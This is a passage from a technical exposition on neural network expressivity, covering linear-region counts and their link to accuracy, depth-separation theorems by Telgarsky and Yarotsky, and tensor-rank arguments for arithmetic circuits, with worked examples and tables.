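| 2,000 | 1,502 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 452 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 68 | 41 |

Qi and colleagues call the decline expressivity saturation. The count first rises, more than tripling between initialization and the end of training on 500 points, and falls only with larger training sets. With 10,000 points the network failed to form a useful decision boundary, probably because it has only about 2,200 adjustable constants and cannot memorise 10,000 random labels. The best it can do is predict roughly even odds everywhere, and a nearly flat function needs few regions. The low count would then result from the failure to fit the data rather than cause it.

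The size of the drop also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points and 10,000 epochs, the standard setup left 452 regions, and a different optimizer left 962. The drop was smaller in a three-dimensional box, where the same architecture had 12,209 regions after 100 epochs with 10,000 points and 6,163 with 100,000 points.

Another of their experiments shows that training can fall far short of what an architecture can do. They trained networks with three layers of equal width on functions of one variable with a known number of pieces. By the bound for lines, a function with 16 pieces needs at least 5 neurons, but training reliably reached an error of 0.02 or less only with 144 neurons. For 24 and 32 pieces, no network of up to 192 neurons succeeded.

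### Do region counts predict accuracy?

In the experiment with 22 neurons, Serra and colleagues found that the number of regions was related to training and test error, but only among networks with at least four neurons in each hidden layer. Networks with a narrower layer could have many regions and still perform badly. Serra and Ramalingam found that their faster estimates were good enough to show the same relationship.

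Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared training methods instead of architectures. Self-supervised methods learn without labels, for instance by making a network respond similarly to two altered copies of one image. They used the same base network for seven methods and counted regions in a plane through three images. On MNIST, a classifier trained with labels had 12,817 regions and 88% accuracy, while the self-supervised method SimCLR had 4,297 regions and 84%. On FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images, the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80% accuracy, but triplet loss, another method that uses labels, reached 82% with 41,413. The self-supervised method MoCo had more than four times as many regions as SimCLR on FashionMNIST and was less accurate.

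Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the seven methods, the correlation between number of regions and accuracy is 0.52 on MNIST and 0.43 on FashionMNIST. The two are loosely related, and much of the relationship comes from the difference between methods that use labels and methods that don't.

Region counts were more useful as a warning sign of collapse. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that keeps the self-supervised method SimSiam from collapsing to nearly the same output for every image. By about step 150 of training, the network had only 5% of its initial regions. The spread of the network's outputs, the usual indicator, began its steady decline only around step 400.

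In architecture search, training every candidate network takes a lot of computation, so researchers look for scores that they can calculate before training. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) uses the number of linear regions at random initialization, averaged over several draws of the weights. On NAS-Bench-201, a collection of architectures with known accuracies, this score had a Kendall correlation of 0.5 with test accuracy, so it ranked about three quarters of the pairs of architectures correctly.

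In practice the score is a rough substitute for the number of regions. *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics* (2021) feeds training examples through the network and counts the distinct on–off patterns. The survey *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives a formula for this count that adds, for each example, 1 divided by the number of examples with its pattern. If three images share one pattern and two others have patterns of their own, the score is 3 × 1/3 + 1 + 1 = 3. With a thousand examples the score is at most 1,000, however many regions the network has.

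A correlation of 0.5 is less impressive if the parameter count predicts accuracy just as well. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) describes the numbers of parameters and arithmetic operations as hard-to-beat baselines. It concludes that no single score computed before training beats them reliably across different kinds of search, and reports that many of these scores largely track the parameter count. Hanin and Rolnick's result gives a reason to expect the same of region counts. If a random network has about one piece per neuron along a line, then counting its regions before training mostly measures its size, and takes more work than counting its parameters.

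## When a limit on regions becomes a limit on accuracy

If a network's output has at most N linear pieces between 0 and 1, one of those pieces is at least 1/N long. The network follows a single straight line on that piece, so its error there is at least that of the best straight-line fit to the target. *Bounds on the Approximation Power of Feedforward Neural Networks* (Mehrabi, Tchamkerten and Yousefi, 2018) describes proofs of this kind as having two steps: count the pieces a network can produce, then relate that number to the error. The bound along a straight line gives the count, since a network with L hidden layers of width W has at most (W + 1)^L pieces on any line. The strength of the resulting error bound varies greatly from one target to another.

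### A curved target

On an interval of length h with midpoint c, the target x² equals c² + 2cs + s², where s = x − c runs from −h/2 to h/2. A line can reproduce c² + 2cs exactly, which leaves s². This remainder is 0 at the midpoint and h²/4 at both ends, so the constant h²/8 is within h²/8 of it everywhere on the interval. The argument used earlier on the unit interval shows that no line does better. The best error is therefore h²/8, wherever the interval lies.

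A function with N linear pieces on [0, 1] has a piece of length at least 1/N, so its error on x² is at least 1/(8N²). Equal pieces attain this bound. The best line on an interval of length h lies h²/8 below x² at both ends, so when the intervals are equal, neighbouring lines meet. Three equal pieces give an error of 1/72. The two-neuron approximation of x² described earlier also has three pieces, but its error is 1/50 because both neurons are off on the first piece, which forces that piece to be flat.

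Putting in the largest number of pieces gives

error ≥ 1/(8·(W + 1)^(2L))

An error ε thus requires a width of at least (8ε)^(−1/(2L)) − 1. For an error of one millionth, the network needs at least 354 pieces, and therefore at least 353 neurons in total with one hidden layer, 36 with two, or 19 with three. Making the error a hundred times smaller requires ten times as many pieces, which raises the bound on the width about tenfold with one hidden layer and about 3.2-fold with two.

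The same argument works for any target that curves. Yarotsky (2017), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, proved that for every non-affine target with continuous second derivatives, the required size at a fixed depth grows at least as fast as ε^(−1/(2L)). Such a target has a line segment along which it bends in only one direction. If its second derivative along a segment of length ℓ is at least μ, the error is at least μℓ²/(16N²), which for x² (μ = 2, ℓ = 1) is the bound above.

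Mehrabi and colleagues apply this to the sum of squares x₁² + … + x_n² on the unit cube. The cube's diagonal has length √n, so the network needs at least √(n/(8ε)) pieces along it. They concede that the dependence on n is small. This is expected for this target, because n copies of a one-variable network side by side can compute the sum, so the size need not grow exponentially with n.

These bounds concern the worst-case gap, and a network could in principle have a large gap at a few points but a tiny average error. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) rules this out for a wide family of smooth targets that includes x². It shows that, at constant depth, the width must grow as a power of 1/ε even when the error is measured as an average squared error. For x², the best line on an interval of length h has a mean squared error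 of h⁴/180, so N pieces leave a root-mean-square error of at least about 1/(13.4·N²), which differs from the worst-case bound only in the constant.

### Building x² from tents

Yarotsky also showed how a deep network gets close to the limit. Let T be the tent function and T_s be s copies of it composed. The construction starts with the line x, which agrees with x² at 0 and 1. It then repeatedly halves the intervals, each time joining the points of x² at the new grid with straight segments.

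On an interval of length h, the segment lies h²/4 above x² at the midpoint. Halving the interval removes this gap, so the correction is a tent of height h²/4. The height does not depend on where the interval lies, so all the tents added in one step are equal, and together they are a scaled copy of a composed tent function. After m steps the approximation is

f_m(x) = x − T_1(x)/4 − T_2(x)/16 − … − T_m(x)/4^m

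At x = 0.3 the first three composed tents have the values 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The successive approximations are 0.15, 0.1 and 0.09375, and the true value is 0.09.

The largest error after m steps is 2^(−2m−2), which is h²/4 for intervals of length h = 2^(−m). Since f_m has 2^m pieces, the lower bound on its error is 2^(−2m−3), half as much. Lowering the whole graph by 2^(−2m−3) removes this factor of two, because f_m never falls below x² and the shift makes the largest errors above and below x² equal.

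Each step adds one hidden layer of two neurons if the output can use the results of every layer, as Yarotsky allows. Otherwise, a third neuron in each layer can carry the running sum. Reaching an error of one millionth takes nine steps and 18 neurons, whereas a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 353. A network of U neurons has at most 2^U pieces along a line, however the neurons are arranged and even if connections skip layers. No network can therefore reach this accuracy with fewer than nine neurons, so the construction uses at most twice as many as necessary.

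Squaring also gives multiplication, through the identity xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2, and Yarotsky uses multiplication to build polynomials and other smooth functions.

### A target that oscillates

Matus Telgarsky used the composed tent T_k as the target. It alternates between 0 and 1 at the points 0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k and so on. Any interval of length 3/2^k contains three neighbouring points where T_k takes the values 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, and every line misses at least one of these values by 1/2 or more. A network with at most 2^k/3 pieces has a piece at least 3/2^k long, so its worst-case error is at least 1/2. This is no better than the error of the constant 1/2, which needs no neurons.

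Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, proved something stronger, that such a network is wrong on a constant share of the inputs. He takes the 2^k points i/2^k, for i from 0 to 2^k − 1, and labels them 0 and 1 in turn. The network's answer at a point is 1 if its output is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. The proof has three steps:

1. A function with t pieces crosses the level 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so its answer is constant on each of at most 2t intervals.
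2. The intervals that contain two or fewer of the points contain at most 4t points between them.
3. In every other interval the labels alternate while the answer stays the same, so at least a third of the points there have the wrong answer.

The share of wrong answers is therefore at least (2^k − 4t)/(3·2^k), which is at least 1/6 if t is at most 2^k/8.

For k = 10 there are 1,024 points, and any network with at most 128 pieces gets at least 171 of them wrong. This bound applies to one hidden layer of 127 neurons and to two layers of ten, which have at most 121 pieces. If the 20 neurons are instead arranged as ten layers of two, they can get every point right. Telgarsky's explanation is that a few extra neurons can correct only a few points in a flat network but a constant fraction of them in a deep one.

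A year later, Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, replaced the points with the average error over the whole unit cube. For any k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs d, he constructs a function that a ReLU network computes with 2k³ + 8 layers, 3k³ + 12 neurons and 4 + d distinct parameters. Every ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2^k neurons differs from it by at least 1/64 on average. (He counts the output as a layer, so the number of hidden layers is one smaller in each case.)

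The target function applies T_K to the first input, with K = k³ + 4. It stays on one side of the level 1/2 on each of 2^K + 1 intervals, while the shallow network has at most 2^(K−2) such intervals along the same direction. The network can therefore change sides within only a few of the target's intervals. Between those changes, the target keeps alternating while the network stays on one side, so the network is on the wrong side throughout at least a quarter of the target's intervals.

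Where a network's output is on the wrong side of 1/2, its error is at least the area between the target and the level 1/2. On each interval except the two at the ends, that area is a triangle of width 2^(−K) and height 1/2, so it equals 2^(−K)/4. A quarter of the roughly 2^K triangles have a total area of about 1/16, and Telgarsky's looser rounding gives 1/64. The constant 1/2 has an average error of 1/4, so the theorem leaves some room for shallow networks to improve on a constant.

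The theorem shows a saving in neurons only when k is large. At k = 10 the deep network has 3,012 neurons, while the theorem rules out only shallow networks with up to 1,024. The deep network first becomes smaller at k = 13, with 6,603 neurons against 8,192. The theorem uses k³ because it also covers networks that take maxima or compute piecewise polynomials. For ReLU networks alone, Telgarsky's bound on the number of intervals is about 2^(k²+k+1), so composing the tent on the order of k² times is enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a version of this kind, in which the deep network has on the order of L² layers, the shallow one has L, and the average error is at least 1/32.

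The target is steep, with a Lipschitz constant (the largest rate at which the output can change with the input) of 2^K. Safran and Shamir cite this as a drawback and prefer targets such as x², which a network could plausibly learn from data.

### Many pieces with little effect

Multiplying T_k by a small number δ leaves the number of pieces unchanged but keeps the function within δ/2 of the constant δ/2. With k = 10 and δ = 0.001, a single hidden layer needs 1,024 neurons to compute the function exactly on the unit interval, one for each of the 1,023 bends and one to give the first piece its slope. The constant 0.0005 approximates the function to within 0.0005 and needs no hidden neurons.

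Telgarsky's argument still applies to the small sawtooth, but the bound shrinks with the height, from 1/64 to δ/64. Yarotsky's sum contains such sawtooths. Its ninth correction has 512 pieces and a height of less than four millionths, so omitting it matters little unless one needs accuracy of that order.

A limit of N linear pieces therefore limits accuracy only if the target differs noticeably from a straight line over a distance of 1/N. Over that distance, the square function differs by 1/(8N²), the full sawtooth by 1/2 if N is small enough, and the flattened sawtooth by at most δ/2 for any N.

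### More pieces than weights

A deep network can have enough pieces and still have a large error, because it can have far more pieces than weights and then cannot set each piece independently.

*Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks*, by Daubechies, DeVore and colleagues, studies this dependence for functions of one variable. With n parameters and enough depth, a network can have more bends than any fixed power of n, but only in functions with "a very special structure". Functions in one such family repeat a pattern with k bends on m separate intervals, stretching or squeezing it to fit each one. Each function has about km bends, but 2(k + m) numbers describe it, and a network needs only on the order of k + m parameters to compute it. For k = m = 100, that is about 10,000 bends from 400 numbers.

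They also proved that deep networks lose essentially no flexibility in exchange. At any fixed width of at least four, and for large enough n, a network can compute every function with n bends between 0 and 1 using a number of parameters proportional to n. A deep network can therefore place as many bends freely as it has parameters, up to a constant factor. Any further bends have to repeat or combine existing ones.

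The tent network in Telgarsky's 2016 paper fits one particular labelling of about 2^(k³) points. The paper also shows that if on the order of k⁹ points (ignoring logarithmic factors) are labelled at random, then for most labellings a network of that size misclassifies at least a quarter of the points, whatever its weights. A network may therefore be unable to fit a target with irregular pieces even when its maximum number of regions is far larger than the target's.

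### Equal counts, unequal power

Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier (2020), in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network*, found a similar problem when comparing architectures. A permutation-invariant network gives the same output when its inputs are reordered, which suits unordered data such as sets. With n inputs, its hidden layer has m groups of n neurons. In each group, neuron j gives one weight to input j and another to every other input, and all n neurons share these two weights and one constant.

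For a fixed number of inputs n, the invariant layer's maximum number of regions grows like m^n, as it does for a fully connected layer with the same mn neurons. With two inputs and four neurons, for example, the invariant layer's four lines come in two mirror-image pairs but can still be in general position, so both architectures reach 11 regions.

Now let the target be x₁ on the unit square. An invariant network gives the same output at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the target is 1 and 0 respectively, so its error is at least 1/2 at any width. The fully connected network computes x₁ exactly with one neuron.

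Takai and colleagues therefore proposed a refined count, the number of classes of equivalent linear pieces. Two pieces are equivalent if a rigid motion (a shift, rotation or reflection) carries one region onto the other and turns one piece's function into the other's. For a fully connected layer, the refined count has the same maximum as the ordinary count of regions, because small changes to the weights give every region a different volume. In the example with four neurons, swapping the two inputs maps three of the invariant network's regions to themselves and exchanges the other eight in pairs, so its 11 regions form only 7 classes.

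The difference grows quickly with the number of inputs. The refined count of the invariant layer is at most (n + α)!/(α!·n!), where α = 2^(m·H(1/m)) and H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). With m = 2 and ten inputs, α is 4 and the limit is 1,001 classes, compared with 616,666 for the fully connected layer. Takai and colleagues show that the refined count still grows exponentially with depth, using a version of the folding construction with folds of unequal length.

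The refined count also has a weakness as a guide to accuracy. All the pieces of T_k between 0 and 1 are mirror images or shifted copies of one another, so its refined count is 1, the same as for a straight line. Yet by Telgarsky's theorem, T_k is one of the hardest known targets for shallow networks. The refined count detects a symmetry in the architecture, but like the original count, it does not depend on the target function.

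### How far the 2019 objection holds

Mhaskar and Poggio were right that an architecture's maximum number of regions does not by itself measure how well it approximates anything. The invariant network and the flattened sawtooth are both counterexamples, and the maximum cannot distinguish these cases because it does not depend on a target function. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, list the count of Montúfar and colleagues alongside Telgarsky's theorem as support for the view that depth increases what networks can represent, but only Telgarsky's theorem bounds an error.

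The objection does not apply when the maximum number of regions is one step in a proof about a particular target. The number of pieces required then depends on the function, as Mhaskar and Poggio asked. Approximating x² takes at least √(1/(8ε)) pieces, while a line needs only one. For x², the resulting bound on the number of neurons is within a factor of two of the number actually needed, which is unusually sharp for a theorem about neural networks. Mhaskar and Poggio also treated Telgarsky's work as a separate kind of result, a proof that some function is hard for networks with a given graph, although its main ingredient is a limit on how often a shallow network's output can change direction.

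Such proofs can show that a network is too small for a target because it has too few pieces, but they can't show that a network is large enough. To show that, someone has to find the weights, as Yarotsky did for x².

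## Tensor rank and the advantage of depth

Counting linear pieces works only for networks whose output is piecewise linear. A network that multiplies its intermediate results has a curved output. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015) used the rank of a tensor to measure the advantage of depth in such networks. They proved that almost every function their deep network can compute requires an exponentially larger network if there is only one hidden layer, whereas Telgarsky's theorem concerns one zigzag function for each depth.

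### Tensors, CP rank and matricization

A tensor with two indices is a matrix, and one with three is a block of numbers with entries T[i, j, k]. If each of N indices takes M values, the tensor has M^N entries, so a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor has 8.

In a product tensor, every entry is a product with one factor for each index, such as T[i, j, k] = a[i]·b[j]·c[k]. With a = (1, 2), b = (1, 3) and c = (1, 5), for example, T[2, 2, 1] = 2·3·1 = 6, and the six numbers in the three vectors fix all eight entries. The rank of a tensor, the smallest number of product tensors that add up to it, is also called its CP rank. (CP stands for CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, two older names for such a sum.)

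Every tensor has a finite CP rank. A 2 × 2 × 2 tensor is the sum of four product tensors, each containing one of its columns of two numbers and zeros everywhere else, so its CP rank is at most 4. In the same way, a tensor with N indices of two values each has CP rank at most 2^(N−1), as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes.

The exact CP rank is hard to find. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, point out that computing such a decomposition is NP-hard in general. Proofs therefore often turn the tensor into a matrix, whose rank is easy to compute. This is matricization: some of the indices number the rows, and the rest number the columns. Suppose T[1, 1, 1] and T[2, 2, 2] are 1 and the other six entries are 0. With the first index on the rows and the other two on the columns, T becomes

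| | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

which has rank 2.

Every matricization of a product tensor has rank at most one, because each entry is a number that depends only on the row times a number that depends only on the column. If i indexes the rows and (j, k) the columns, for example, these numbers are a[i] and b[j]·c[k]. Every matricization of a sum of Z product tensors therefore has rank at most Z, so the CP rank of a tensor is at least the rank of any of its matricizations. The tensor in the table has CP rank exactly 2, since it is the sum of two product tensors and has a matricization of rank 2.

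This lower bound can be far below the CP rank. A product of three vectors with ten entries each has 28 free parameters, and a 10 × 10 × 10 tensor has 1,000 entries, so one should expect to need at least 36 products (1,000/28 rounded up). The formula that Borsoi and colleagues quote gives a CP rank of 36 for almost every such tensor with complex entries. Every matricization has a side of length ten, so the lower bound can't exceed 10.

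### Circuits built from sums and products

An arithmetic circuit is a network whose units compute either a weighted sum or a product of their inputs. Cohen and colleagues arranged these units as in a convolutional network. The input consists of N patches x₁, …, x_N, for example the 64 squares of 4 × 4 pixels that make up a 32 × 32 image. The first layer applies the same M representation functions f₁, …, f_M to every patch. Each function could be a neuron, or a bump that is high when the patch resembles a certain template. Cohen and colleagues argue that about 100 functions should be enough for natural images, because earlier work had modeled small image patches well with a mixture of 64 Gaussians.

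The circuit's remaining layers compute weighted sums, as an ordinary convolutional network does, but they omit the ReLU and pool neighbouring values by multiplying them instead of taking their maximum or average. Long products easily overflow on a computer, so the practical version, called SimNets, works with logarithms.

Whatever the weights are, the output (the score for one class of images, say) has the form

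h(x₁, …, x_N) = sum over all d₁, …, d_N of A[d₁, …, d_N] · f_(d₁)(x₁) · … · f_(d_N)(x_N)

Each term uses one of the M functions for each patch. There are M^N possible choices, so the coefficients A form a tensor with N indices and M^N entries. If none of the functions f₁, …, f_M is a weighted sum of the others, every score function h has exactly one coefficient tensor. With 64 patches and 100 functions, the tensor has 10^128 entries. The circuit doesn't store these entries, because its weights determine them.

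A circuit with one hidden layer has Z channels. Channel z forms a weighted sum of the M values at each patch, with weights w_z1 at the first patch, w_z2 at the second and so on, and multiplies the N sums together. The output adds up the channels with weights c_z. Multiplying out the brackets gives

A[d₁, …, d_N] = sum over z of c_z · w_z1[d₁] · … · w_zN[d_N]

so each channel contributes one product tensor. The number of channels that a function needs from this shallow circuit is therefore exactly the CP rank of its coefficient tensor.

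The deep circuit merges the patches in pairs. Its first hidden layer has r₀ channels. Each channel forms a weighted sum at every patch, then multiplies the sums for patches 1 and 2, for patches 3 and 4, and so on. The second hidden layer forms r₁ weighted sums of the r₀ products from each pair, then multiplies the sums for neighbouring pairs, which gives groups of four patches. After log₂ N hidden layers only one group is left, and the output is a weighted sum of its channels. A deep circuit with Z channels in every layer can compute anything that a shallow circuit with Z channels can, because the weighted sums in its later layers can copy the channels from the layer before.

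### Four patches by hand

Take N = 4 and M = 2, and let each patch be a single bit, 0 or 1. The two representation functions are f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = 1 − x. A deep circuit with r₀ = 2 and r₁ = 1 can compute

h = (x₁x₂ + (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)) · (x₃x₄ + (1 − x₃)(1 − x₄))

Each bracket is 1 if its two bits are equal and 0 if they differ, so h tests whether x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄. The first hidden layer multiplies the values within each pair. The second adds the two products of each pair and multiplies the two sums.

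Multiplying out h gives four products, and the coefficient tensor has 16 entries, of which four are 1. These are the entries with d₁ = d₂ and d₃ = d₄. Now let the odd positions (d₁, d₃) number the rows and the even positions (d₂, d₄) the columns:

| | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **(1, 2)** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **(2, 1)** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
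| **(2, 2)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This matrix has rank 4, so the shallow circuit needs at least four channels. Four are also enough, one for each product in the expansion.

With other weights, the first pair contributes some 2 × 2 matrix P and the second pair a matrix Q, and A[d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄] = P[d₁, d₂]·Q[d₃, d₄]. The odd-even matricization is then the Kronecker product of P and Q, which one obtains by replacing every entry of P with that entry times the whole of Q:

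| | |
|---|---|
| P[1, 1]·Q | P[1, 2]·Q |
| P[2, 1]·Q | P[2, 2]·Q |

The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of the two matrices' ranks. For example, if P and Q are invertible 2 × 2 matrices, the Kronecker product of their inverses is the inverse of P ⊗ Q, so P ⊗ Q has rank 2 × 2 = 4.

The lower bound depends on assigning one position of each pair to the rows and the other to the columns. If positions 1 and 2 index the rows and positions 3 and 4 the columns, the same tensor gives a matrix of rank one, because h is a function of the first pair times a function of the second.

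The circuit in this example uses the same weights at every position, as a convolutional network does. A shallow circuit with shared weights gives the same output when two patches are swapped, because its products do not depend on the order of the patches. It cannot compute h at any width, since h is 1 at (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 at (1, 0, 1, 0), and its worst-case error is at least 1/2. Cohen and colleagues conclude that weight sharing limits a shallow network much more than a deep one. Their main theorem therefore lets the shallow circuit use different weights at each position.

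### Any number of patches

For one pair, the deep circuit produces an M × M matrix that is a sum of r₀ products, and its rank is at most r = min(r₀, M). Each merger takes the Kronecker product of two such matrices and so squares the rank. With 16 patches and r = 2, the ranks after the four mergers are 2, 4, 16 and 256. With N patches the final rank is r^(N/2), and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that, for almost all weights of the deep circuit, a shallow circuit needs at least

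Z ≥ min(r₀, M)^(N/2)

channels to compute the same function. If M and the number of channels in every layer all equal r, this gives:

| Patches N | r | Entries of the coefficient tensor | Weights of the deep circuit | Channels the shallow circuit needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 26 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 65,536 | 122 | 256 |
| 64 | 2 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 506 | 4.3 billion |
| 16 | 10 | 10^16 | 3,010 | 100 million |
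| 64 | 10 | 10^64 | 12,610 | 10^32 |

With 16 patches and r = 2, the shallow circuit has 256 channels with 33 weights each, or 8,448 weights in total, while the deep circuit has 122. With 64 patches, the shallow circuit has 554 billion weights and the deep circuit has 506.

When r₀ is at most M, the bound is exact. Multiplying out the deep circuit gives terms that each contain one of r₀ possible products from each of the N/2 pairs, so at most r₀^(N/2) different products can occur. The later layers only change the coefficients of these products, so adding channels there cannot increase the number of channels that the shallow circuit needs.

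### The order in which patches merge

Depth alone does not guarantee this advantage. Suppose a second deep circuit merges the odd-numbered and even-numbered patches separately and joins the two groups only in its last hidden layer. In the odd-even matricization, each channel of that layer contributes a matrix of rank one. The second circuit needs 4.3 billion channels in that layer to compute a typical function of the first deep circuit with 64 patches and r = 2, even though both have the same number of hidden layers.

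Buczyńska (2018) found the rank for any way of dividing the positions in *The Hackbusch conjecture on tensor formats*. She draws the order of merging as a tree with the patches as its leaves, and allows a slightly more general rule for combining channels than the circuits use. If every branch has rank r, with r at most M, the matricization of almost every tensor has rank r^c, where c is the smallest number of branches that must be cut so that no piece contains both row and column positions. If neighbours are merged first, separating odd from even positions takes N/2 cuts, one in each pair of leaves, and gives rank r^(N/2). Separating the first half of the patches from the second takes one cut and gives rank r. With eight patches, separating 1, 2, 5 and 6 from the rest takes two cuts and gives r².

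Buczyńska's method shows that the CP rank of most tensors grows exponentially with the number of patches for a tree of any shape, balanced or not. The most lopsided tree is a chain, in which patches join one at a time. Borsoi and colleagues describe a type of recurrent network that has this form.

Chains and balanced trees can replace each other with a fairly small increase in rank if the patches stay in the same order. Garzón Mora and Haase (2026), in *Containments of Tensor Network Varieties*, recount an earlier theorem that, for 2^k leaves, a chain of rank r^⌈k/2⌉ can represent everything that a balanced tree of rank r can, and that no smaller rank is enough. For 64 patches that is r³, compared with the r^32 channels of a shallow circuit. A bad order can also force a chain to have a much larger rank. *Tensor Decomposition Meets Knowledge Compilation* (2025) considers the function that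 tests whether two n-bit strings are equal, which is the example above with the bits in a different order. If all the bits of the first string come before those of the second, a chain needs a rank of at least 2^n, because the matricization between the two strings is a 2^n × 2^n identity matrix.

### Why the bound holds for almost all weights

Some deep circuits compute functions that a small shallow circuit can also compute. For example, if the first layer's weights are the same in every channel, the coefficient tensor has rank one. The theorem shows that the weights of such circuits form a set of measure zero in the space of all weights, like a line in a plane, so weights drawn at random from any continuous distribution fall in this set with probability zero.

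For four patches with r₀ = 2 and r₁ = 1, one can write down the exceptions. The 4 × 4 matrix has rank below 4 only if its determinant, det(P)²·det(Q)², is zero. Write U and V for the 2 × 2 matrices of first-layer weights at patches 1 and 2, and s₁ and s₂ for the second-layer weights of that pair. Then

det(P) = det(U) · s₁ · s₂ · det(V)

which is zero only if s₁ or s₂ is zero or if the two channels have proportional weights at patch 1 or at patch 2. The same is true for Q and the second pair.

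The proof shows that the exceptions have measure zero without listing them. The list would be long for larger circuits, because the Kronecker products they add up could cancel. Every entry of the coefficient tensor is a polynomial in the circuit's weights, and so is the determinant of any square block of the matricization. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so it is enough to find one choice of weights for which some block of size r^(N/2) has a non-zero determinant. When r is 2, the circuit that tests whether neighbouring bits are equal provides such weights, because its block is the identity matrix. The analogous test for patches with r possible values works for any r. These circuits use the same weights at every position, so the theorem also holds for deep circuits with shared weights.

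The proof also rules out arbitrarily good approximation. A sequence of matrices of rank 3 or less cannot converge to a matrix of rank 4, so a shallow circuit with too few channels stays at some positive distance from the deep circuit's function. The theorem does not give the size of that distance, which may be very small.

### Removing one layer at a time

Cohen and colleagues also compared circuits of intermediate depth. A circuit with L₂ hidden layers merges patches in pairs in all but its last hidden layer, which multiplies all the remaining groups at once. Before that last layer, each group contains 2^(L₂−1) patches. If one treats every group as a single large patch, the circuit has only one hidden layer, and the earlier argument applies to N/2^(L₂−1) patches instead of N. To reproduce almost any function of a deeper circuit, its last hidden layer needs at least

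r^(N/2^L₂)

channels, where r is now the smallest of M and the numbers of channels in the first L₂ hidden layers of the deeper circuit. A deeper circuit with 64 patches can have up to six hidden layers, and the bounds for shallower ones are:

| Hidden layers of the shallower circuit | Channels needed if r = 2 | Channels needed if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 100 |
| 4 | 16 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 256 | 10^8 |
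| 2 | 65,536 | 10^16 |
| 1 | 4.3 billion | 10^32 |

Removing a layer squares the number of channels needed. The bound on this number depends on the depth of the shallower circuit but not on that of the deeper one. A circuit with two hidden layers can compute functions that require 4.3 billion channels in a circuit with one. For any fixed depth, the number of channels needed to compensate for having one layer fewer grows exponentially with the number of patches.

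For ReLU networks, exponential gaps between two fixed depths took much longer to prove. *Every Layer Counts* (2026) reviews the earlier work, in which the exponential lower bounds for fixed depths applied only to networks with a single hidden layer. Other results, such as Telgarsky's, cover deeper networks but require the depth of the efficient network to grow.

### Almost all functions and single hard functions

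Most proofs that depth helps use a single function, or family of functions, that is hard for shallow networks. Telgarsky used a sawtooth, and Eldan and Shamir used a function that oscillates with the distance from the origin. More recently, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) constructs functions of n bits that a ReLU network of constant width and about n layers computes exactly, and shows that a network with d layers of width w can compute them only if w^d is at least proportional to 2^n. The proof requires the outputs to be exact, because a threshold circuit (a network whose units output 0 or 1) of constant depth and polynomial size can compute the same outputs rounded to exponentially fine precision.

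Cohen and colleagues objected that such proofs do not show how common hard functions are. A deep network might compute a few functions that are hard for shallow ones, while shallow networks handle the rest just as well. In the circuits Cohen and colleagues study, finding one hard function proves that almost all are hard, because the coefficients are polynomials in the weights. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen, Sharir and colleagues, 2017) calls this kind of advantage complete. The argument does not carry over to ReLU networks, whose outputs are not polynomials in the weights. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (2016) shows that the advantage of depth in convolutional ReLU networks is not complete.

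Rank and the number of linear regions also behave differently under random weights. Hanin and Rolnick found that random ReLU networks have far fewer regions than their architecture allows, whereas a random deep circuit almost always has an exponentially large CP rank, which reaches the maximum when r₀ is at most M.

However, "almost all" refers only to the functions that the deep circuit can compute, which are a tiny part of all functions of the form h. With 64 patches and r = 2, the circuit has 506 weights and the coefficient tensor has 1.8 × 10^19 entries, so the deep circuit, too, can represent almost none of these tensors. The 2017 overview acknowledges that an advantage in expressive power does not show that the additional functions are useful for any real task.

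This bears on Mhaskar and Poggio's objection because the rank in these proofs, unlike the maximum number of regions, is a property of a particular function, so the number of channels required depends on the target. For example, a target that is a product of one function per patch has rank one, and a single channel can compute it. But the targets in the theorem are functions computed by a deep circuit with random weights, and the proof does not connect them to images or speech.

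Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, showed that gradient-based training of networks equivalent to tensor decompositions tends towards solutions of low rank. He also found that predictors of extremely low rank can fit standard image-recognition datasets. For such data, a network may not need the high rank that almost all settings of its weights would give it.

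## Tensor rank in other architectures and its relation to error

The rank theorem of Cohen and colleagues covers circuits that multiply neighbouring values and have no ReLU, whereas most networks in use add, take maxima and apply ReLU. Researchers have extended the rank argument to ordinary convolutional, recurrent, self-attention and graph networks. They usually simplify the network until its output is a polynomial, prove a result about the simplified version, and then test the prediction on the original network.

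### Replacing products with ReLU and pooling

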